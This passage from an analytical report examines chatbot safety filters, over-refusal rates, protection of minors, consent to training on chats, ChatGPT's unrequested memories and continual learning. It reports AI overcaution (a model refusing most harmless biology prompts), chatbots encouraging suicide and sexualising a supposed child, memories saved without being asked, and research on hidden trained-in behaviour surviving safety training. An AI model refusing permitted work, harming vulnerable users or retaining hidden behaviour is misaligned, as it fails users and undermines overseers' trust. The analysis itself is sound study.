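Xu and colleagues tested several shields on an early version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion weights. Their filter checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either, the chatbot suggested a new subject, chosen at random from 1,087 safe ones. For example, when a user said he made fun of old people, the chatbot suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan.

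The researchers measured safety on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. To measure engagement, they showed other people pairs of ordinary conversations, one with the shielded chatbot and one with the original, and asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation. A score of 50% means people liked both equally.

| Version | Safe replies when provoked | Preferred to the original | Changed the subject in ordinary conversation |
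|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0% | – | – |
| Abuse filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Abuse filter also trained on attacks | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Topic avoidance | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Abuse filter and topic avoidance | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Model trained to change the subject itself | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |

The best single filter made the chatbot much safer without a clear loss of engagement. Among the shielded versions in the table, only the one that used topic avoidance alone did significantly worse than the original. Its frequent changes of subject do not seem to be the reason, because the version that combined topic avoidance with an abuse filter changed the subject just as often, and people liked it as much as the original. Xu and colleagues could not explain the difference. The low score may be partly due to chance, so it is weak evidence that avoiding topics always puts people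 off.

Blocking listed words achieved little. On conversations from Reddit, a classifier flagged 10.0% of the original model's replies as unsafe. Blocking every word on one list reduced this to 9.1%, and blocking every word on another reduced it to 7.9%. The model could still be offensive using only permitted words.

Refusals trained into the model were less reliable than a separate filter based on the same classifier, but they have a practical advantage because anyone who obtains a copy of a model can run it without the filter. The wording of a refusal also mattered. People liked a model that suggested a new subject about as much as the original, but only 40% preferred one that apologised and said it wasn't sure what to say over the original. Neither a new subject nor an apology of this kind would suit someone who has just mentioned being bullied.

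A filter can even make a chatbot more popular. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) gave new users of the Chai app different chatbots and counted how many returned after 30 days. They trained some versions on edits that users had made to chatbots' replies in the app. The percentages below are increases in retention over the simplest version, which was trained on novels.

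| What the chatbot learned from | Filter in use | Average safety score | Increase in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | No | 50.5% | – |
| Only edits that passed a safety check | No | 70.2% | 20.6% |
| All edits | No | 45.7% | 27.6% |
| All edits | Yes | 62.2% | 34.5% |

A chatbot that learned from all edits was less safe but more popular than one that learned only from safe edits. Adding a filter to the less safe chatbot improved both safety and user retention. The researchers conclude that a moderate level of safety is best for retention, but the versions also differed in their training data, so the experiment cannot establish an ideal level.

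It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. The researchers worked for Chai, and they do not report how many users took part or how much the results might vary by chance. They describe the filter as rejecting unsafe messages from users, so it may have worked differently from a check on the chatbot's replies. An automatic classifier assigned the safety scores. Retention is also a doubtful measure of benefit, as the GPT-4o update showed. *The irony of having a clean AI chatbot* (Kang, 2024) recounts that a chatbot on Chai encouraged a depressed Belgian man to take his own life, which he did.

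### Whose language do filters block?

Shields can make a chatbot worse at talking to people who speak a minority dialect, the same people whose ratings a filter can discard, as described in the previous section. An average engagement score can hide this loss because the group is small.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They tried four ways of making its output less toxic: further training on harmless text, two methods that adjusted its choice of words as it wrote, and a filter that picked the least toxic of ten possible replies. They then compared harmless tweets in African-American English with equivalent tweets in what they call White-aligned English.

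Their main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With one of the methods that adjusted word choice, this ratio rose as the researchers increased the method's strength, and reached almost 400 at the highest setting. The other method of this kind roughly doubled perplexity on harmless White-aligned tweets, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

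Perplexity cannot measure the effect of the output filter, because the filter acts only after the model has written its replies. The researchers therefore also asked people to compare continuations of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they produced worse continuations when the tweet was in African-American English, and those continuations were especially likely to stray from the tweet's subject.

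Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the examples that classifiers learn from. Annotators who do not know African-American English often label it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments mention minorities in order to attack them. A classifier trained on these examples associates both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. A stricter filter makes this bias worse. Speakers of the dialect may have to write differently to get a good answer, or stop using the chatbot.

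GPT-2 is far weaker than today's models, so the size of these effects probably no longer applies. But the same problem could occur in any filter trained on biased labels, however good the chatbot is. A developer can check for it by running the filter on harmless messages from different groups and comparing how many it blocks from each. The overall error rate would not reveal the problem if most of the test messages came from the majority group.

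### How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model requests that they know to be harmless and counting its refusals:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{harmless requests made}}$$

The result depends heavily on the requests. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used 913 harmless prompts from a collection of requests designed to look suspicious. Mistral-7B, a small open model, refused 1.33% of them (about 12), and SafeMoE-XL refused 1.86% (about 17). A program counted a reply as a refusal if its opening resembled a standard refusal phrase. This method can miss refusals worded unusually, and it also counts a reply that starts by declining but then helps.

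*RefusalBench* (2026) found far more over-refusal in biology. The researchers gave models 12 harmless research prompts, five times each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of the attempts. When they framed the prompts in four other ways, it refused in 83.3% to 100% of attempts. A biologist with questions like these would have got almost no help. However, 12 prompts are too few to represent biology as a whole, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

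Other models refused much less often for all types of request. With the original framing, DeepSeek R1 refused none of 180 attempts, a third of which involved borderline requests that Claude Opus 4.7 always refused. A low refusal rate may therefore mean that a model distinguishes well between harmless and dangerous requests, or that it hardly distinguishes between them. Framing also made a large difference. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of attempts with the original framing and 86.7% with one of the others.

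Because harmful replies are usually rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose one reply in a thousand is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million replies, it would block 950 harmful ones and miss 50, but also block 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine out of ten blocked replies would be harmless, even though the filter classified about 99% of all replies correctly.

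A single accuracy score can hide this. The F1 score used to test *LiSA*, for example, combines both kinds of error and depends on how common harmful cases are in the test. To predict how a filter will affect users, a developer needs the two error rates separately, measured on messages from its own users.

### Human reviewers and warnings

People can catch mistakes that a filter misses, particularly if they know the subject. Stanley and Lettie suggest that an organisation could have experts check replies before or after users receive them, keep a few staff for difficult cases, or employ a full workforce to write answers with a model's help. Only a check beforehand prevents a user from reading a bad reply. A later check allows a correction, but the user may already have acted on the reply.

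Reviewing every output before it is shown is sometimes feasible. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted well over 90,000 tweets in 16 hours. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, 17 people working without a break could have read them all before they appeared. Microsoft could have afforded that, though the delay would have made Tay less entertaining. This would be impractical for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and people may not want a stranger reading their private conversations.

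Automatic filters also depend on human work. To build one for ChatGPT, OpenAI needed labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. Kang reports that about 51 workers in Kenya labelled such texts for less than $2 an hour, through a contractor called Sama. Some suffered nightmares, depression and anxiety. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

Kang argues that a utilitarian would accept this, because the filter benefits some 180 million users and harmed at most a few hundred workers. But OpenAI could have built the filter and also paid for higher wages, shorter shifts and psychological care. A utilitarian should prefer that option, since it would have prevented much of the suffering at a small cost to each user.

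Warnings are much cheaper, but Stanley and Lettie note that controlled studies do not support the idea that disclaimers make people use chatbots more responsibly. They suggest that a chatbot might do better to express doubt within its answer. A hedge such as "I'm not certain, so check with a food safety agency" comes when the user needs it, while a general notice on a website is easy to forget.

A warning may not protect the company either. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said customers could not be expected to know which parts of the site were more accurate. When New York City's chatbot gave answers that could have led people to break the law, the city added a disclaimer and kept it online.

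### Keeping minors out

Developers and lawmakers often consider filters and warnings insufficient for children. A filter that checks one message at a time may let a harmful conversation continue. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. A character who claimed to be 21 engaged in a sexual exchange with a researcher posing as a 12-year-old. After Character.AI filtered one message, the character tried to move the supposed child to a private chat.

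In November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Such a rule protects minors only if the company can identify them, and it doesn't protect adults. Meta limited BlenderBot 3 to adults, for example, but the chatbot still made offensive remarks.

OpenAI chose to change the product for minors instead of excluding them. On 19 August 2026, it began releasing ChatGPT for Teens, which filters content that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders (Koh, 2026, *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*). OpenAI's system automatically switches registered users to a teen account if it detects that they are under 18. Any such system will leave some teenagers with adult accounts and wrongly restrict some adults, who will have to prove their age to get full access, possibly by handing over an identity document.

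Involving parents is also only a partial safeguard. In a test that Brinsa mentions, researchers linked four parent accounts to ChatGPT accounts and deliberately held high-risk conversations. Two of the parent accounts received no warning. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result gives parents a reason not to rely on the alerts.

Koh argues that governments should make age checks compulsory. Ambrose (2026) disagrees in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calling age verification and blanket bans ineffective measures copied from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, which would not cut children off from useful tools. US states have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, and Ambrose warns that a patchwork of laws could be hard to comply with and still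 fail to protect children.

The two positions differ partly because chatbots have different uses. Teenagers would lose a great deal if they were banned from using a homework helper, but nothing worth keeping if they were banned from sexual role-play. Age checks are therefore easier to defend for services whose main activity is unsuitable for children than for general-purpose chatbots.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and does not bar minors from using them. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Because these extra duties depend on that knowledge, a company that never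 asks about age may avoid some of them. The reminders are also a form of warning, which has the weakest evidence of any kind of shield.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care instead of voluntary commitments. The advocacy group points to claims that Character.AI contributed to several teenagers' suicides. A voluntary rule like Character.AI's is also weak because a new owner could drop it.

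That is now a real possibility, because Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their notice reserves the states' right to object but does not block a sale. According to Brinsa, one bidder would pay $10 million for the app and users' past conversations, but only if it can get the conversations without asking users for permission again.

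## Do users agree to be learned from?

People who confided in Character.AI's characters can hardly have expected a stranger to buy their conversations. They could reasonably complain even if the buyer used those conversations to train a perfectly safe chatbot.

The same objection applies whenever a developer trains on a chat without the user's agreement. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to help her brother, who has started gambling again. The developer trains on the conversation, and the next model gives slightly better advice about gambling. Nobody is hurt, but she mentioned her brother to get advice, not to improve a product. Under the principle of purpose limitation in data protection law, a company should use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for.

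An output filter can't meet this objection because it only affects what the chatbot tells people. The developer has to leave the conversation out of training or get the woman's agreement. Scatter Lab did neither when it built the chatbot Lee Luda from private messages, and South Korea's regulator penalised it.

### Training by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) compares 28 privacy policies and help pages from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. It concludes that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, that conclusion rests on a notice inside its chatbot, because its written policies did not mention AI training.

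The table's entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google follow the companies' own current policies where these cover the point. The remaining entries come from King and colleagues and may be out of date.

| Developer | How a consumer can refuse training | How long it keeps chats | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Some indefinitely | Accounts from age 13; a parent can control training on a linked account |
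| Anthropic | Refuse at sign-up or later in the settings | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | No users under 18, but no age check at sign-up |
| Google | Switch off "Keep activity" | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours if the setting is off | Ages 13 to 17: training only if they opt in; under 13: a parent must enable the chatbot, and "Keep activity" is unavailable |
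| Microsoft | Opt out | For limited periods, with exceptions | No training on signed-in users under 18 |
| Meta | No clear way | Some indefinitely | Accounts from age 13, with no stated exception for training |
| Amazon | Not specified | Some indefinitely | Unclear |

Anthropic and OpenAI do not train on business customers' conversations by default, and King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tier system. This practice also shows that developers can run a chatbot without training on every user's conversations.

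Until it changed its terms in 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Anthropic said that under the new terms, existing users had to choose by 8 October whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude. Requiring a choice is fairer than setting a default that users never see. But Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed the new terms as opt-out because Anthropic may train on a user's chats unless the user disables the setting.

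Whether a default amounts to agreement depends largely on whether people know about it. King and colleagues argue that they mostly don't, since few people read privacy policies or change default settings. The information is also scattered, and the researchers needed six OpenAI documents to work out the company's rules. They did not survey users, so their study doesn't show how many would object if a developer asked them. King and colleagues recommend that the law require developers to ask first.

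OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone". The label is fair in that users do benefit from what a model learned from others, but it includes only the benefit, and King and colleagues think it is meant to make people feel guilty about refusing.

Refusing can also take repeated effort or mean losing useful features. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to opt out in each browser, because the choice is saved only there. With Gemini, Google's chatbot, a user who switches off "Keep activity" also loses the connection to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). A person who leaves the setting on to search their email has not really agreed to training.

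Opting out doesn't always keep a user's chats out of training. If a user with "Keep activity" switched off sends feedback on a reply, Google may collect that user's chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files, and train on them. A complaint about a recipe could therefore lead Google to train on that morning's conversation about a divorce. Google's settings also don't stop it from anonymising chats and using the data to improve its services.

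In Europe, Google does not claim that users have consented to most of this training. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a company's "legitimate interests". Google relies on legitimate interests when it improves its models with people's chats, but on consent when it trains on their voice recordings. It therefore asks users before training on the audio of a spoken conversation, but not before training on the transcript, which contains the same private information. Users who don't want their chats processed this way may object, but they have to do so on their own initiative.

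### What ChatGPT remembers without being asked

Memory raises the question of consent again, because a chatbot can keep a detail that the user mentioned only in passing. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in ChatGPT, using records donated by 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested them from OpenAI under the GDPR. Sixty-five of these users had stored memories, 2,050 in total.

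ChatGPT's records show when it saved a memory, so the researchers could trace each memory to the user's preceding message. They searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found such a request in 84 of them, or 4%. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% of memories without being asked.

A phrase search can miss requests, such as "I'm vegetarian, so keep that in mind", and count statements that aren't requests, such as "I can't remember my password". The listed phrases are also all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of unrequested memories could therefore be somewhat lower than 96%.

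A larger study suggests that language made little difference. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found none for 95.36% of the memories.

Users had not asked ChatGPT to save these memories, but they may still have authorised it to do so. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT might save useful details "without you needing to ask". Users could delete a memory, but only if they knew about it. When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, ChatGPT did not always display its "memory updated" notice.

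Some of the memories were also of a kind that OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save unless asked. Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28% of the memories, and data that the GDPR specially protects, such as data about health or religion, in 7%. These figures are rough because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and its labels matched the researchers' own judgement only 74% of the time on a sample.

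Most memories reflected what users had written, but a few included guesses. After one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a similar guess about an illness might not be. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT can turn a temporary symptom into a lasting description of a person. However, they rated about 3.6% of memories as a high or extreme privacy risk, about the same share as for conversations.

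Both studies cover an older form of memory. In 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a system that reviews past chats in the background and builds a picture of the user. Users can read and correct a summary of that picture. Counting how many memories a user requested no longer makes much sense with this design, since the system gathers them without requests. A summary is easier to check than a long list of notes, but it may leave out the detail a user would most want to delete.

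### Other people's secrets

When a woman tells a chatbot about her brother's gambling debts, she can agree to training on her own words, but she can't agree for him. He may not know that she mentioned the debts, and even a perfect consent form for users wouldn't give him a say.

Developers handle information about other people partly by making users responsible for it. Google tells people to get permission before recording others in a live conversation with Gemini. But hardly anyone would ask a brother's permission before seeking advice about him, and expecting them to would be unreasonable. People often seek advice because they can't yet talk to the person concerned.

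Another approach is to remove identifying details before training. Microsoft told users that it removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data. King and colleagues warn that context can still identify someone. If the conversation mentions that the brother is the only vet in a small town, his neighbours could recognise him even with his name removed.

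Researchers can be more careful when they work with fewer people. *MemUse* (2026), a study of long-term conversations with a chatbot, had 40 participants who explicitly agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers told them to share only what they were comfortable making public, then used a language model to look for details that could identify participants or anyone they had mentioned. People reviewed and removed what it found. This was possible with 1,872 sessions, but a company with a billion users would have to leave nearly all of the checking to software.

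Users could also leave personal details out of their questions. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword questions before they reach the chatbot, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for ways to quit. In a test on about 36 questions, nearly all the reworded versions revealed less about the user, and most still got an equally useful answer. The woman could similarly ask how to help a relative who gambles. This works less well when the answer depends on the details, for example if her brother takes a medicine that can cause compulsive gambling.

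Information about third parties can also reach people who know them. Language models sometimes memorise and repeat personal data, and attackers have repeatedly got around the safeguards against this. Google lets people ask it to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's replies. That would help the brother only if he found out about the replies and they were false, but an accurate account of his debts could embarrass him just as much.

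### Can users take their words back?

Agreement means less if a person can't change their mind, and opting out does not remove what a model has already learned.

Users lose control of some chats even before training. When Google sends chats to outside reviewers, it first disconnects them from users' accounts. This protects users' privacy from the reviewers, but it also means that deleting a chat does not delete the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years.

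Once a model has been trained on a user's data, the most reliable remedy is to discard the model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made three companies delete personal information and the algorithms they had trained on it. None was a large developer of language models. A regulator is unlikely to destroy a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people because one person wants to withdraw a conversation, so a right to withdraw that depended on this remedy would be almost worthless.

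Developers can instead train a model not to repeat personal data, as Anthropic does. That shields people from the model's outputs but does not undo the learning. It may spare people a user mentioned in her conversation some embarrassment, but it doesn't help her if she objects to the company using the conversation at all.

Developers can respect a user's change of mind more easily before training than after. *MemUse* gave participants a month to withdraw and excluded the data of the one person who did. A chatbot developer could also store conversations for a month before training on them, and remind users that they can still refuse. This form of delayed activation would allow time for withdrawals as well as safety tests, but it would rule out updates as fast as Cursor's.

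Developers could also build models from which data can be disconnected later. King and colleagues mention that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has developed language models that let data owners decide when a model may use their data. This would suit a hospital or publisher with a large collection better than millions of individuals with a few conversations each.

### Who is left to learn from?

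If some groups refuse training more often than others, the chatbot learns mainly from the people who remain. Let $s$ be a group's share of all users, $p$ the proportion of the group that allows training, and $q$ the proportion of everyone else that does. If people chat equally often, the group's share of the training conversations is

$$s' = \frac{sp}{sp + (1-s)q}$$

Suppose speakers of a minority dialect make up 10% of users. If 40% of them allow training, compared with 80% of everyone else, their share of the training data falls to 5.3%. The chatbot may then get worse at their dialect relative to others, even if nobody treats them as trolls.

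No published study seems to have measured how opt-out rates differ between groups of chatbot users. King and colleagues studied policies rather than users and have no figures on who opts out. The memory studies don't answer the question either. Of Zaman and Hoque's 1,057 users, 291 had no stored memories. Some may have switched memory off, but the researchers couldn't tell which, and the memory setting is separate from the training setting.

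Some groups may refuse more often than others. Zaman and Hoque rated 4.1% of women's conversations as a high or extreme risk to health privacy, compared with 3.4% of men's. The rate was 5.5% in Brazil and 3.2% in India. People who discuss sensitive matters have more reason to refuse. If they do, chatbots will learn least from conversations about pregnancy, addiction or mental illness, where a bad answer can do serious harm. But these people may also be too busy or worried to look for a setting, so the difference in refusal rates could be small or even reversed.

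The rules also skew what the models learn. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers by default, so their models learn more from personal use than from use within companies. OpenAI and Google can still train on an opted-out user's conversation if it comes with feedback, so they learn about these users mostly when a reply has pleased or annoyed them.

A developer could measure the skew without reading anyone's chats, by comparing opt-out rates across countries and language settings. Correcting it is harder. In the dialect example, the developer could give the remaining speakers' conversations extra weight until they again counted for 10%. But if the speakers who opted out were mostly those with something painful to discuss, extra weight on the remaining conversations would not replace what the chatbot would have learned from the missing ones.

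Microsoft has argued for training on consumers' conversations by telling users that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. That is a good reason to want people to take part, but it doesn't entitle a company to the conversations of people who would refuse if asked. A developer that lacks examples of a dialect can pay people who speak it to contribute some, and they can then decide what to reveal.

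## Is it better to restrict learning or to restrict exposure?

Even if every user agrees to let a developer train on their conversations, the developer still has to decide how much the chatbot may learn from them and how much of its output people may see. Most of the moral argument has been about learning, particularly whether a chatbot that changes after release is more dangerous than one that stays the same.

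### The case for a predictable program

The argument for restricting learning is older than Tay. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011), in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, describe trusting a program as leaving it to do something that matters to the user, who doesn't know exactly what it will do. Each good result encourages the user to trust it again. But past results are evidence only if the program that produced them is still in use. A program that rewrites itself can become a different one under the same name without its users noticing.

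We go on trusting people as they change, but Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that software is different because it can change abruptly, even several times during one conversation, while people usually change gradually. They also think that nobody could properly test a program that changes like this in a reasonable time, since the tests would have to cover whatever it might become. A built-in safeguard might not help, because later changes could disable it. They conclude that the risks of imitating human adaptability outweigh the benefits in almost all situations, and that programs should be "boringly predictable".

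After Tay, the same three researchers applied this argument to Microsoft. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) point out that ordinary software stops changing when a company releases it, so somebody can usually trace a fault to the code and repair it. Nobody may be able to do this with software that learns from the public. They argue that a developer should expect such software to misbehave in unexpected ways, and that ignorance of its future behaviour is no excuse. On this view, it hardly matters whether Microsoft could have predicted the particular attack on Tay, because it released Tay knowing that it could not predict everything Tay would become.

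The argument proves less about today's chatbots than it seems to. The 2011 paper argued for limits on neural networks as well as on self-modifying programs, and every large language model is a neural network. Even with frozen weights, a model isn't fully predictable, because it can answer the same question differently on two occasions and nobody can list everything it might say. But freezing the weights does keep old test results relevant. If a frozen model gives bad advice in one of every thousand conversations about medicines, it will probably do so at about the same rate next month, provided people ask similar questions.

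*In-Cell Learning* identifies "loss of certification", rather than computing time, as the main drawback of continual learning. It proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, so that the test reports still refer to a file that exists. This solves only part of the problem, because if the running model has learned anything, some of its answers have changed, and the old tests did not cover the new answers.

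### The case for learning after release

Peter Lee was surely right, in his apology for Tay, that no team can foresee every misuse without learning from mistakes. But Microsoft could have learned from its mistakes without letting Tay learn from users. A company can release a chatbot with frozen weights, read the conversations that go wrong, correct the faults and release a new version. Lee's argument supports letting the public use an imperfect chatbot, but not letting them change it.

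Miller and colleagues would also have limited public use. They think Microsoft should first have experimented with volunteers and controlled what the volunteers could say to Tay. Such a trial might have exposed the "repeat after me" function, since any curious tester could have tried it. It would probably not have shown what happens when a message board organises against a chatbot, because people who volunteer to help Microsoft are unlikely to behave like 4chan users.

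A better argument for continued learning is that the world changes while a frozen system does not. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) makes this argument about reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase a reward signal. The paper describes four kinds of change: a system can alter its own surroundings, as when a recommendation service changes what its users like; the surroundings can change for other reasons; the operator's goals or the law can change; and situations can arise that were missing from the training data. In the paper's simple simulation, a program controlled a pendulum whose joint gradually rusted. The fixed version failed as friction built up, while the version that kept learning maintained its performance.

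A chatbot can go wrong in a similar way without any change to its weights. If a regulator withdraws a medicine, a chatbot that still recommends it is giving dangerous advice, even if the advice used to be good. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that communities also change what they consider acceptable, sometimes quickly, and that AI systems have to keep up.

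Behdin and colleagues also cite two commercial successes. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor updates it every 1.5 to 2 hours based on users' reactions. After being trained this way, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, used continual learning to match drivers with passengers and earned more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Its developers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested it by switching between methods before using it everywhere.

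Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed systems are not a safe alternative because they either get worse or need people to intervene, and both involve risks. Most chatbot developers already intervene by training and releasing a new model every few months. Behdin and colleagues accept that such retraining can count as continual learning, but they object to people deciding when and how to do it, and would rather leave this to the system. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to stay the same for ten years, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether somebody must approve a change before it affects users. Approval matters much more for a new way of answering depressed teenagers than for a better way of balancing a pendulum.

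The argument also applies only where a feedback signal "exists and can be trusted", as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. Cursor Tab and Lyft come close to meeting this condition, since they can record whether a programmer accepts an edit or a passenger gets a ride. But Behdin and colleagues also count click-through rates as reliable feedback, even though a recommendation service that changes its users' tastes, which is their own example, can earn more clicks by making people want what it offers. Approval of a chatbot has the same weakness, as the GPT-4o update showed. The case for continual learning is therefore good for code suggestions but much weaker for advice about health or relationships.

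Learning can also undo a system's safety training. Behdin and colleagues suggest that a system that keeps learning could adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested a similar idea by adding fixes for toxic language, bias and harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, a small, older model. None of the methods preserved all the earlier fixes while adding new ones. The worst method trained three fixes separately and then merged them, which left the model's toxicity rate at 99% and lowered its safety rate on harmful requests from 10% to 8%. A larger, newer model might do better, but a developer can't assume that each new rule will leave the previous ones intact.

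### Which mistakes are worse?

Either kind of limit can be too loose or too strict, and the resulting mistakes affect different people.

| Mistake | Who bears the cost | Who can see it | How long it lasts | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns a bad lesson | Later users and bystanders | Someone who recognises the bad replies; tracing them to a lesson is harder | Until the developer removes it, and possibly into later models | Often only by losing good lessons too |
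| The system misses a good lesson | People whom the lesson would have helped | Almost nobody | Until a similar lesson gets through | Yes, if the developer kept the conversation |
| A bad reply reaches a user | The user and bystanders | The user, if they know enough | The reply is brief; its effects may be permanent | The filter can be changed, but not what the user did |
| A filter blocks a harmless reply | The user who asked | The user, at once | Until the developer changes the filter | Yes, usually quickly |

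Unsafe behaviour can persist long after a model learns it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived later safety training. It also reviews experiments in which one model passed traits to another through generated text that showed no sign of those traits. A developer that trains its next model on text from the current one could pass on unsafe behaviour this way, even after withdrawing the model that first learned it. Attempts to remove the behaviour may damage useful abilities or leave traces in later models. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that once a system has absorbed unsafe behaviour, filters have more to catch and recovery from an incident costs more.

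Missed lessons are usually easier to recover. If a training filter discards a food scientist's correction by mistake, the developer can restore it next month if the conversation still exists. This favours caution about what to train on when a developer is unsure. It also gives the developer a reason to keep conversations longer, which privacy-conscious users may not want.

Restrictions on learning can easily become excessive, because users don't complain about improvements they never see. A biologist knows when a chatbot has refused a harmless question, but she can't know that it would have given a better answer if it had learned from another biologist last week. A developer who responds mainly to complaints will therefore loosen an output filter that blocks too much, but not a training filter that does the same.

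How long a mistake stays in the system is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. If a chatbot tells someone just once that alcohol is safe with an opioid, the person may die. When a single reply can be that harmful, the developer needs to shield users from dangerous outputs even if the process for learning from users is excellent, because the bad advice might come from the model's original training.

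The remaining difference is fairness. When a developer learns from users with few restrictions, most people get a slightly better chatbot, and a few may suffer a serious harm that they did not choose to risk. People can reasonably prefer the better chatbot if the worst likely result is a rude joke. But if the worst likely result is that the chatbot encourages a suicidal user, better recipes for a million other people do not compensate that user.

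### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations a day with a chatbot, each with one reply. All the figures in this example are invented. One percent of the conversations, or 10,000, are hostile attempts to teach it something bad. Before training on them, the developer runs a filter that catches 90% of the hostile conversations and wrongly discards 5% of the others:

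$$10{,}000 \times 0.10 = 1{,}000 \quad \text{hostile conversations get through}$$

$$990{,}000 \times 0.05 = 49{,}500 \quad \text{good conversations are lost}$$

The filter removes 5.5 good conversations for every hostile one, but 940,500 good conversations remain. If the good conversations it removes are a random sample, the chatbot will learn almost the same things without them. Hostile conversations fall from 1% of the training data to about 0.1%.

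The loss matters more if it falls mainly on one group, such as dialect speakers whom the filter mistakes for trolls. If dialect speakers account for 2% of the good conversations, the filter could discard half of theirs and about 4% of everyone else's, and the overall error rate would still be 5%.

Most of the 1,000 hostile conversations that get through may have no noticeable effect. Suppose one of them does, and spoils one reply in 10,000 until the developer removes the lesson 30 days later. If $N$ is the number of replies a day, $p$ the share that the lesson spoils, $d$ the number of days it lasts and $f$ the share of bad replies that an output filter catches, the number of bad replies that reach people is

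$$H = N \times p \times d \times (1 - f)$$

| Measures | Bad replies that reach users |
|---|---|
| No output filter, lesson removed after 30 days | 3,000 |
| Output filter that catches 90%, lesson removed after 30 days | 300 |
| No output filter, lesson removed after 3 days | 300 |
| Both the filter and removal after 3 days | 30 |

In this example, finding the lesson ten times faster helps exactly as much as a filter that catches nine bad replies in ten. Finding it sooner also avoids blocking harmless replies. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of those would block about 300,000 of them in 30 days while stopping 2,700 bad ones.

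The calculation assumes that the output filter can detect what the training filter missed. If the developer uses the same classifier for both, the classifier that missed the lesson will probably miss the bad replies too. Then $f$ is close to zero for this lesson and nearly all 3,000 bad replies reach users, even if the filter catches 90% of bad replies in general.

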